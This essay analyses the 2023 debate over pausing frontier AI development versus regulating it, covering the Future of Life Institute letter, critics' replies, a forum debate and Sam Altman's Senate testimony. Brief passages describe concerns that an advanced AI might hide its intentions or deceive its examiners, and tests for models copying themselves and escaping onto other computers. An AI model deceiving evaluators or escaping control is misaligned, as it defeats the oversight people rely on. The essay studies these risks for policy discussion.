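# Regulating AI or banning it: the 2023 pause debate and the argument that regulation legitimises continued development

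## What a pause, a ban and regulation are, and what the critics claim

The 2023 pause debate is about whether governments should stop companies from building more powerful AI systems, temporarily or permanently, or let them continue under regulation. It began in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the company's most capable language model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About two months later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that he supported "pre-deployment risk assessments" and licensing requirements like those in other high-risk industries, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how such licensing could work. Critics have argued ever since over how his request for regulation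 affected the call for a pause.

No country then had a law in force specifically for models of this kind. In the United States, general law applied, such as civil rights statutes, consumer protection and agencies' power to recall defective products. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the pause, pointed to these in *Stop the AI Pause*, along with two recent federal documents, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both documents were voluntary guidance, and neither gave officials the power to refuse permission for a training run. Italy stopped ChatGPT under privacy law, not because of the model's capabilities. Its data protection authority saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data, as PYMNTS reported in *Calls to Pause AI Development Miss the Point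 of Innovation*. Companies meanwhile continued their AI work. Digiday's *As AI attention builds, so does the tension with how to handle it* reports that Microsoft was previewing advertisements for its ChatGPT-powered Bing search engine amid the calls for a slowdown.

### The terms, and two kinds of law that strain them

Journalists used these terms loosely from the start. Fortune (2023) called the letter's request both a "pause" and a "moratorium" in the same report. A commentary in The Conversation called it a "six-month ban on artificial intelligence development", although the signatories had written that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. The terms need fixed meanings because the dispute is about whether one measure has replaced another.

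A *pause* is a halt to a defined activity, such as training larger models, for a set time or until some condition holds. A *moratorium* is a pause imposed by a government or a treaty. The letter's signatories wanted laboratories to pause and, if that could not happen quickly, governments to impose a moratorium. A *ban* is a legal prohibition with no end date. *Regulation* allows an activity to continue if the people doing it meet stated conditions, and *licensing* is regulation that makes the activity unlawful without prior permission from an authority. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* illustrates licensing with an analogy it calls glib. A state worried about hammers could require every buyer to get a permit, or it could let anyone buy a hammer and prosecute assault. Both are regulation, but only the permit requires official approval before the purchase.

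The *developers* in this dispute are companies that train AI models, mostly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Since nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, many proposals use a *compute threshold*, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Engineers count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP).

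A pause, a ban and regulation are easier to tell apart in a list of policies than in a debate. *A+AI* (2024), a survey of proposed remedies, lists licensing under one heading and the six-month pause under another, along with the indefinite worldwide freeze that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had demanded. When researchers and activists debated pausing AI online later in 2023, they could not agree on what "pause" meant, according to *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the exchange. One participant, David Manheim, had opened *What's in a Pause?* by warning that agreeing or disagreeing with a policy that has no details means little. He concluded afterwards that many opponents had been attacking something the supporters never proposed.

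California's law on new nuclear plants can reasonably be called regulation, a moratorium or a ban. Under the statute, whose text LegalFix reproduces, no new nuclear fission plant may receive land-use permission or certification until the state's energy commission finds that a demonstrated, federally approved means of disposing of high-level waste exists and reports this to the legislature. Four named reactors were exempt. This reads like a condition on a licence, which is a form of regulation. The California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) describes the provision, which dates from 1976, as a moratorium, and Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) calls it a ban. In form the law is a moratorium, because the state halts new plants until a condition is met. But no utility could meet that condition itself, because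 none could make the federal government solve waste disposal, so the law has worked as a ban on new plants for half a century.

An AI law could also amount to a ban, by accident or by design. The letter's signatories wanted safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), doubted that developers could meet a strict requirement to prove safety within decades, let alone six months, because the main worry is that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. A licensing law with that requirement would be a ban. Barnett meant this as a warning, since he thought a long halt would probably do net harm, but someone who wants a long halt could use the same passage as a guide to drafting a law. He also observed that moratoria tend either to lapse quickly, like the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function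 research (experiments that give pathogens new abilities), or to become entrenched. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident was meant to last three months and became part of a complete phase-out.

The opposite case is a ban with wide exceptions. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, outlines a prohibition that would keep large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres and restrict research that raises general capabilities, but let companies continue running their existing systems. This would amount to a ban for a developer planning a larger model, while a bank using today's models would see it as light regulation or not notice it. Most participants in the 2023 debate pictured something similar: a prohibition above a threshold such as the training compute of GPT-4, with smaller models either free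 or subject to an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. If legislators widen the exceptions far enough, the law stops being a ban. For example, a law that allows training above a threshold only with an authority's approval is a licensing law, even if it is called a ban.

So "ban" and "regulation" mean little until one names the activity (training, release, use) and asks whether anyone could in practice satisfy the conditions.

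### Three claims about the calls for regulation

The *substitution claim* is that developers' calls for regulation displace a pause or ban that legislators might otherwise adopt. It predates the pause letter. *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), an essay in The Intercept by a former MIT Media Lab researcher, distinguishes between no legal regulation of a technology, moderate regulation that does not much hurt profits, and restrictive regulation that curbs or bans deployment. It says the industry supports the first two and opposes the last. If that is right, developers should call for regulation most loudly when a stricter measure has support, and the stricter measure should stall once a milder one is proposed. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) makes a related argument about binding law, which it says safety evaluations and alignment techniques steer regulators away from, towards voluntary standards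 that the industry controls.

A request for regulation is not by itself evidence of substitution. The signatories of the pause letter also asked for new regulatory authorities, audits, certification and liability, all to be developed during the pause. Some signatories did not want developers to stop. *Why They're Worried* (2023), which draws on interviews with signatories, found that they agreed on the need for significant regulation but disagreed about how severe it should be; one did not "want OpenAI (or any other company) to stop doing what it's doing." The substitution claim holds only if regulation replaced a halt when the two could have gone together.

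The *legitimation claim* is that regulating an activity makes continuing it look approved and so harder to stop. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, presented a version of it to the Senate in September 2023. In his *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, he called transparency rules, bias audits, ethical principles and individual consent "half-measures" that are necessary but liable to leave the impression that "lawmakers have done enough". He argued that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a given system should exist at all. If the claim is right, the question of whether to build drops out of politics once rules are in place, even where developers fought those rules.

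Hartzog's testimony supports the legitimation claim less than some of its proponents would like. He recommended licensing, to make companies justify their systems before they enter the market, and outright prohibitions for the most dangerous designs. According to Tech Policy Press, Brad Smith of Microsoft also asked for licences for advanced models at the same hearing. A critic of half-measures and one of the largest developers therefore both wanted licensing, at least in name. Whether licensing is a half-measure depends on how often the authority would refuse a licence.

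The *entrenchment claim* is that the rules developers ask for protect the largest firms from rivals. It usually accompanies the charge of *regulatory capture*, which means that the regulated industry shapes regulation to serve its own interest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials know less than the companies and must go to them for expertise. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* says more bluntly that incumbents often write the rules that bind them. If the entrenchment claim is right, large firms should back requirements that small firms and open-source developers oppose, and the market should become more concentrated after the rules take effect.

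Any of the three claims can hold without the others. A rule that costs every firm the same could displace a ban without entrenching large firms. Where a ban has no prospect of passing, large firms can still shape the rules to keep out competitors. A law that developers opposed until the final vote could still leave the public feeling that the problem has been dealt with. Evidence for one claim can even count against another. For example, a licence so demanding that only three companies in the world can obtain it supports the entrenchment claim, but it is hard to describe as a half-measure.

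The critics therefore want opposite things. Those who allege entrenchment mostly find the proposed rules too strict, while those who allege legitimation find them too weak. A September 2026 article in The Indian Express included both camps. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, said that "regulation is not enough" and called for an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier development, which counts as a ban in the sense used here because it has no end date. Jack Dorsey, the former chief of Twitter, objected that "Protecting a company's commercial advantage is not a 'safety goal'", and David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture through fear. The two camps overlap in places. Dorsey supports independent evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but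 it contains the answers* (2024) rejects licences as impractical and anti-competitive but still calls for a dedicated regulator. The Intercept's essay makes both the substitution claim and the entrenchment claim, noting that big firms can more easily pay for specialised compliance teams and may prefer mild rules to none.

### The rival explanation, and four questions

Developers may also be asking for rules in good faith, because none of them can safely slow down alone. *Pause For Thought* argues that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to observe a pause, so a pause without enforcement only sets back the cautious. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and on developers' own safety commitments, raises a similar worry about badly designed regulation, which could work as an honour system and leave AI development to people less concerned about the risks. Hartzog, a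 critic of the industry, accepted part of the premise when he doubted that every company in an unregulated market could hold out forever "when there is so much money on the table".

Both this explanation and the substitution claim usually predict that developers will ask for rules. Their predictions differ when a legislature considers a strict measure that would bind all competitors equally. A developer kept from slowing down only by its rivals should welcome the measure, or at least not fight it, while one that wants regulation in order to avoid a halt should fight it hardest. Much of what companies have said is consistent with either view. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that the industry must slow the pace of capability gains, but said explicitly that this did not mean stopping.

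People who argue about which reading is correct often infer the effect of a request for regulation from its motive, but the two need separate evidence. Motives are also mixed. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide to the technology, quotes the journalist Kevin Roose on sceptics who suspect that laboratories talk up the danger as a form of marketing. Even a request made for that reason can produce a binding law, and a sincere request can still crowd out a ban. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that capture "need not be a corrupt" process. The Intercept's essay gives the example of the Partnership on AI, an industry body co-founded by Mustafa Suleyman. His colleague Joichi Ito said Suleyman had wanted something more substantive than whitewashing, but thought the body was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". If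 Ito was right, Suleyman's good intentions are not evidence of how the body affected legislation. Nor would an embarrassing lobbying memo show that the rule it favoured was a bad one.

Four questions, put to each case in turn, keep the two apart:

1. *Which stricter measure was a live option?* If there was none, regulation had nothing to displace. A bill with votes behind it, or an order that some authority had the power to issue, is better evidence here than an open letter.
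2. *What did developers ask for in public?* The details matter more than the word "regulation", for the reasons California's statute illustrates.
3. *What did they lobby for?* A gap between the public request and the private one is evidence about motive. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company may openly want exactly the rule that suits it.
4. *What then happened to the stricter measure, and to development?* This is the question about effect, and the order of events does not settle it. A member of the Natural Resources Defense Council's clean energy programme told Insurance Journal that no California utility had "the slightest interest" in building more nuclear plants, given their cost. If so, the state's fifty-year ban may have prevented few reactors. In the same way, a pause that fails after developers ask for licences may never have had the votes.

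## The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote the two-page open letter of March 2023 after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-governmental organisations. The other signatories saw it only when the Institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Someone shared the embargoed text on social media, and false names got onto the list of signatories before staff were ready to publish.

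Prominent signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Three researchers at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, also signed. The Future of Life Institute's list of signatories did not include the head of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta.

### What the signatories asked for

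The signatories asked AI labs to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, and universities could have kept studying smaller models. The Future of Life Institute said the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors". The letter included no plan for what to do if the safety work was unfinished after six months, although the Institute conceded within days that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

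The letter used a product, GPT-4, as its threshold, which immediately caused problems. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Institute answered that a pause could use a compute threshold, but gave no number. OpenAI by then disclosed too little about how its models worked for outsiders to work out the number themselves.

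The signatories also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". The Future of Life Institute believed that the leading laboratories would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve this pressure. Verification would have been harder, because somebody would have had to know which companies held enough chips for a large training run and what they were doing with them. No agency had that job, and the signatories listed "oversight and tracking" of large pools of computing power among the things to build during the pause. The pause would therefore have begun before there was a system to verify it.

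For the fallback, a government moratorium, the signatories named no government, statute or penalty.

The letter was more specific about how to use the pause. Laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that systems following them were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. As precedent for that phrase, a footnote cites the OECD's AI Principles, which set a much weaker standard: systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". Cars on public roads meet the OECD's standard but probably could not meet the letter's. The two standards would produce very different laws, and the letter leaves open which would have been enough.

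The letter called for developers to work with policymakers during the pause on new authorities, audits, certification and liability rules. It also called for watermarking and other ways to tell real media from synthetic and to trace leaked models, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

The signatories wanted the companies to take part while officials drafted the rules, so critics who see regulatory capture in the developers' later visits to legislators are objecting to something the signatories had asked for.

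The signatories were therefore asking for a pause in order to regulate. A ban would have needed no safety protocols, since nobody would have been training the systems they covered. The signatories also presented their demand as something OpenAI had already accepted in principle. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now."

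The historical examples used to support the pause were less consistent. The Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had halted certain experiments agreed which ones to prohibit and how to do the rest safely. That was a pause followed by regulation. The letter's footnote instead lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as technologies on which society has "hit pause". Few people expect cloning or eugenics to resume, even with safety protocols, so a reader could reasonably suspect that the AI pause would last longer than six months.

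### The replies of March and April

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in TIME that six months was far too short. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, he wrote, and making superhuman intelligence safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He argued that researchers could not learn by trial and error, because a failed first attempt would kill them. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. The letter had also used the word "moratorium", but his proposal was a ban and had almost nothing else in common with it. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. They should also be willing to destroy a rogue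 data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement.

The next reply came from researchers whose work the letter had cited in support. Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major had written "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In a 31 March statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they objected that the signatories had put imagined "powerful digital minds" ahead of harms already happening. They named worker exploitation, the taking of data on a massive scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulation to make companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and to hold them accountable for their products' outputs. They also rejected the idea that society could choose only the speed of a race that companies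 had started for profit.

This criticism is partly unfair. The four researchers wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, yet they endorsed its watermarking proposal, which bears directly on synthetic media. Its liability clause also resembles their own demand for accountability. The Institute answered that concern for present and future harms was not mutually exclusive. But the critics had a point about the pause itself. A halt to training above GPT-4 would not have helped an artist whose work was already in GPT-4's training data, or the contractors who filtered its outputs. For them, the useful part of the letter was its list of regulations.

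Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, opposed the pause outright and gave their reasons on 7 April in an online conversation, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). LeCun called a delay in research a new kind of obscurantism and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press. He favoured regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, but not research and development. He thought that discussing how to make human-level AI safe before anyone had at least a blueprint for it was like designing seatbelts for a car that did not exist. Ng expected such systems to take decades, perhaps fifty years, and did not see how a six-month delay at the start would help. He doubted that competing companies could be persuaded to slow down, and thought it would be even worse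 for a government to force them to. He supported more safety research, transparency and auditing, which the letter also called for.

LeCun distinguished between products and research and objected to regulating research, but in the same conversation he said that OpenAI's work on its GPT models was product development and no longer research. If so, his objection did not apply to the training runs that the signatories most wanted to stop. He could still argue that a model in training has not reached the public, and that regulators should wait until it does. The signatories wanted the check to come earlier because they worried about what a larger model might be able to do.

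Sam Altman of OpenAI responded to the letter on 13 April, at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He agreed with some of it, calling caution and more rigour on safety "really important", but did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address it", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*. Business Insider quoted him as saying that OpenAI had spent "more than six months" studying GPT-4 between the end of training and its release. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'*.

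Altman's complaint about nuance was fair, given the vague threshold. But the six months he cited came after training, and the signatories had asked for a halt before it. If OpenAI had no successor to GPT-4 in training, agreeing to the pause in April would have changed little for the company in the short run, but he did not agree. He may have objected to the precedent, to binding the company when its rivals had promised nothing, or simply to a badly drafted text. His remarks at MIT are consistent with any of these.

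Of these critics, only Yudkowsky wanted a stricter measure than the signatories did. LeCun and Ng wanted milder ones, and so in a sense did the four researchers at odds with the industry, who asked for disclosure and accountability without a halt. The industry's harshest critics, as well as LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, therefore presented regulation as an alternative to a pause, whereas the letter had proposed both as parts of one plan.

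### The September 2023 debate

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a written debate on pausing AI. It ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has many members who worry about AI. The introduction to *AI Pause Debate Week* said the letter was unlikely to pause development, but credited it with drawing attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk. Nearly all the participants thought AI was dangerous, so they disagreed mostly about whether a pause would work.

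*Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, distinguishes several positions. It calls the letter's request the *simple pause*, in which companies stop for six months or somewhat longer and then resume. Nobody in the debate would defend it, although several participants had signed the letter. According to Alexander, the letter was a compromise between positions, and people signed to show support for one of those positions rather than for the compromise. He also wrote that most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. If they were right, every laboratory could have observed the pause without changing its plans.

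A second group preferred to delay the pause until the danger was near, an approach Alexander called the *surgical pause*. Its supporters reasoned that safety researchers learn most from advanced models, so six months just before the first dangerous system would be more useful than six months in 2023. The length would depend on the lead over less careful competitors. If the leading laboratories were two years ahead, they could stop for just under two years and still be first. One leading laboratory could in principle do this alone, by using its lead for safety work, and an anonymous researcher at a major laboratory argued for conditional pauses of this kind. The plan depends on how close the danger is and how large the lead is, and nobody knew how to measure either with confidence. Supporters proposed estimating both conservatively, which in practice means stopping early and not for too long.

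David Manheim argued for what Alexander called a *regulatory pause*, in which companies would wait only until an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration was ready. The agency would readily approve small models and trivial new uses of old ones, and test new frontier models for dangerous abilities, for example by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. This is closer to the letter than the simple pause is, since the signatories also wanted authorities, audits and tracking in place before training resumed. The main difference is that the letter's pause could end after six months even if none of these were in place.

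Alexander's comment on this position runs against the claim that regulation legitimises continued development. He argued that regulators predictably err by stopping good things along with bad ones, citing nuclear power, medicines and housing in San Francisco. He expected that an AI regulator with the same habits would slow progress by orders of magnitude or stop it completely. On this view, someone who wants a halt should welcome regulation, which may also outlast a ban because fewer people object to it. However, his examples all involve strict licensing, and officials have no approval to withhold under a law that only requires companies to publish safety documents.

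Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, defended a longer halt. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), he agreed with Manheim that the world needed a pause on large training runs and that it should rest on an agreement among countries and international corporations. People who take this position think an advanced AI might deceive its examiners, or be dangerous even inside a test laboratory, so an agency's approval would be little evidence of safety. Alexander thought an indefinite moratorium might delay dangerous AI by a few decades at most, because countries outside it would continue development, training methods would become more efficient, and chips would get cheaper. Eventually someone could train a dangerous model on ordinary equipment, and the authorities would have to restrict ordinary computers.

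Nora Belrose argued against any pause in her post *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She predicted that illegal laboratories would appear inside the countries that paused, renting hardware abroad, and that the least cautious researchers would join laboratories in other countries, perhaps working remotely. She expected legal laboratories to exploit the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building models that had fewer parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) but used them more efficiently. Safety research that might also increase capabilities would need government approval, which would slow it down. The decision to lift the pause would become a political dispute with little connection to the state of the research.

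### Objections to a temporary pause

The most common objection was that anyone who did not pause would catch up. The Future of Life Institute had replied in March that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins a race to build a system nobody can control. The first point holds if the leaders are more than six months ahead, since a two-year lead would shrink only to eighteen months. It does not hold for a longer or second pause, for which supporters relied on treaties and on denying advanced chips to countries that refused to join. In the comments under Belrose's post, Gerald Monroe cited the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that such agreements fail, while Manheim argued from the same history that arms treaties had left fewer nuclear states than there would otherwise have been. Manheim later said Monroe had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he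 had thought, though not that it was impossible.

Another objection concerns *compute overhang*, the computing power that builds up unused while training stops. Chipmakers keep improving their chips during a pause, so when it ends, companies can train on much better hardware at once. Capabilities then rise in one jump instead of by steps that researchers could have studied. If the computation a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, the same budget would buy about 19 per cent more after a six-month pause and 32 times as much after a ten-year pause. (Companies could also stockpile chips in the meantime, which would make both increases larger.) The objection therefore has little force against the letter, but considerable force against a long moratorium. Governments could lift a long pause gradually by raising the permitted amount of computation in steps. Belrose doubted that they would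 manage it, because other countries would be catching up and the pressure to end the restrictions quickly would grow.

Belrose also argued that safety research needs strong models. In her view, AI safety work done before there were interesting systems to study had been worse than useless, because it led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan objected that some of that early work, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had got important things right. A simpler reply is that the letter asked laboratories to spend the pause making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable", and GPT-4, which had just come out, would have remained available for study. Researchers could have spent the six months experimenting on the strongest model in the world. Belrose's objection would matter more for a ten-year pause, since the paused models might differ too much from the ones that eventually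 followed.

The participants also disagreed about the evidence from existing models. Belrose saw companies' success in training language models to refuse harmful requests as a sign that safety research was going well. Others replied that a system with different aims of its own might learn to behave the same way while people had power over it. Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, which he found encouraging because evidence could eventually settle it.

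Matthew Barnett raised the last main objection, that a temporary pause becomes permanent. He thought that moratoria tend to become entrenched, and that an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing the accumulated computing power at the worst moment, or need ever harsher international pressure to survive. Manheim doubted that a policy would stay in force after everyone had agreed it was irrelevant, though he accepted that restrictions might delay advanced AI by a decade. Alexander thought most pauses would end by themselves as hardware became cheaper, but he was not entirely reassured. He wrote that people a century ago would have been surprised to learn that California could effectively ban building houses. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, and the chance of death or severe decline within a century *without* AI at more than 50 per cent. Someone with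 these estimates could fear AI and still regard a permanent halt as a disaster. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite halt, so he would not have counted permanence as an objection.

These objections are mostly weak against the pause the signatories actually proposed, because it would have lasted only six months. The more damaging criticism is that six months was too short to accomplish anything. The supporters' best answer was that a pause could help politically. The Future of Life Institute hoped it would "channel the political will" for the slower work of building institutions, and reported that UNESCO was already using the letter to press its member states on AI ethics.

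### After six months

More than 30,000 people had signed by 21 September 2023, the day before the six months ran out, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The count had reached 27,565 by 5 May 2023, about six weeks after the letter was published, which is about 87 per cent of the 31,810 signatures the Institute displayed in 2026. No leading developer had paused by the time the six months ended. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, complained that the companies acknowledged "the potential need for a pause" but could not or would not say when or how they would slow down.

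The Institute now asked for registration of large accumulations of computing power, audits of powerful systems, and deployment licences only for developers who proved their systems safe, secure and ethical. A month later it joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in an open letter whose title began *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. This looks like a retreat from a pause to licensing, which OpenAI had requested in Washington in May.

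The Future of Life Institute did not retreat on the content of regulation. In September it linked to the same policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*, that it had published on 12 April, three weeks after the date on the letter and a month before OpenAI's request. The letter itself had already called for authorities, audits and tracking. Aguirre said in September that the letter "wasn't just a warning; it proposed policies". He still wanted governments to be able to halt development when it became dangerous, and said that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now".

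Judged by the order of events, the Institute retreated between March and September. In March the letter asked companies to stop training, help build the rules and then resume. In September the Institute asked for rules while training continued, and the licence it described applied to deployment, so a company could train a model of any size and seek permission only before releasing it. The Institute had dropped the pause, the only part of the letter that would have stopped a training run straight away. It is unclear whether the letter's authors ever expected to get a pause. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Institute, said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see "how people responded". He was struck by how many of them wanted regulation.

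Several of those involved never thought the pause was a realistic option. Fortune (2023) reported in June that Musk had not thought anyone would agree to it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called it "sort of a collective action problem" and guessed that it was meant to start a conversation. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said it was "not plausibly implementable". Musk's remark is the strongest evidence of the three, since Pichai and Gomez ran companies that would have had to stop. The signatories had no bill to support, and no authority had said it was considering a moratorium. The nearest thing to a formal request came in the same week, when the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed the letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to use its existing powers to stop new GPT releases. OpenAI went on releasing models. Aguirre pointed to polls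 in which Americans preferred a slowdown and distrusted the companies to regulate themselves, but public support makes a pause a realistic option only once a legislator drafts a bill.

During these weeks, developers publicly asked for caution and general regulation, and none of the largest asked for a halt. They had made such requests before the letter. By 31 March the Future of Life Institute had already written that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had acknowledged the risks and "called for regulation". This weakens the version of the substitution claim in which the companies began calling for regulation to escape the pause. A milder version is still possible, in which they repeated an older request more loudly and more specifically once a pause was under discussion.

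The companies' private lobbying positions are harder to establish from this case because there was no pause bill for them to oppose. A company could avoid the pause by continuing to work. The case doesn't test the good-faith explanation either. Pichai may have been right that no laboratory could stop alone, but no legislature proposed a rule binding all of them that he could have supported or opposed.

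The six months passed and development accelerated. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had "if anything" sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure for larger models while lobbying aggressively against regulation. He also listed what governments had done, including a US executive order, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain and the European Parliament's vote for the EU's AI Act. Most of this came after the six months had ended. In September 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, had counted "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws. Since there was no new regulation during the six months, it cannot have displaced the pause then, though the prospect of it may have.

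## OpenAI in 2023: a licensing request in Washington, lobbying in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, eight weeks after the date on the pause letter, Sam Altman told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee what kind of regulation OpenAI wanted. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush record of the hearing, appeared the same day. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before Congress to "plead with us to regulate them".

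Since 2022, OpenAI had been lobbying officials in Brussels to narrow the European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI bill then before any legislature. The documents mostly support the reading that OpenAI wanted strict rules for systems that did not exist yet and light rules for the ones it was selling, though critics saw a contradiction between this lobbying and its request for licensing in Washington.

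### The licence Altman asked for

Altman suggested in his opening statement that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for specific rules, Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. It would also apply safety standards, and a model would have to pass them before release, including tests for dangerous abilities such as copying itself and escaping onto other computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

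Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold would lie. Altman said the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to define capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, open-source developers and individual researchers would face lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for "what these models are capable of today". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

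On that description, OpenAI would not have needed a licence for anything it then sold. Altman's own example of a threshold, a model's ability to persuade, makes this less certain. Earlier in the hearing he had told Senator Josh Hawley that the models' growing ability to persuade and manipulate was among his greatest concerns. An agency that took the persuasion test seriously might have required licences starting with GPT-4.

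In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) was largely asking Congress to make compulsory the testing and auditing that OpenAI said it already did. He described the long evaluation of GPT-4 that he had already cited in April, outside experts who looked for dangerous outputs, and a preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, of whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously. The new constraint would have been a regulator's power to refuse a licence. When Senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, Altman agreed without hedging that it should be able to. Montgomery did not want a new agency, and IBM preferred rules for particular high-risk uses, enforced mainly by existing regulators.

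Hawley then asked whether the witnesses supported the six-month pause. (The rush transcript prints Altman's answer under Hawley's name.) Altman repeated that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and added that it had no plans to start in the next six months. He thought the letter had the wrong frame. He argued that nobody would know whether to resume or pause again after a "calendar clock pause", whereas audits and safety standards would make that clear. He expected OpenAI to find something it did not understand at some point and need to stop, but he saw no reason yet to hold off training the next model.

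Altman therefore accepted a pause in principle, on a condition that OpenAI itself would judge. He was less clear about what power his agency would have over training, which the letter's signatories wanted to halt. He told Kennedy that the tests would come before deployment, but in his reply to Hawley he spoke of standards that a model must pass "before training". Approval before training would have to rest on the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of its previous model. An agency with that power could have stopped GPT-5 before training began, whereas one that tested finished models could only have kept it off the market.

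Several people at the hearing doubted that any agency would work. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Altman thought they already could, but said he would welcome clearer law. Marcus thought lawsuits were too slow, since they can take a decade. He shared Hawley's worry about regulatory capture, in which the government might appear to act while only keeping out "the little players". Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" a new agency if it lacked money and scientific expertise.

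### The argument against stopping

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a plan a few paragraphs long for governing systems well beyond GPT-4. It is the clearest text in which a developer offers regulation as the alternative to stopping. They defined superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

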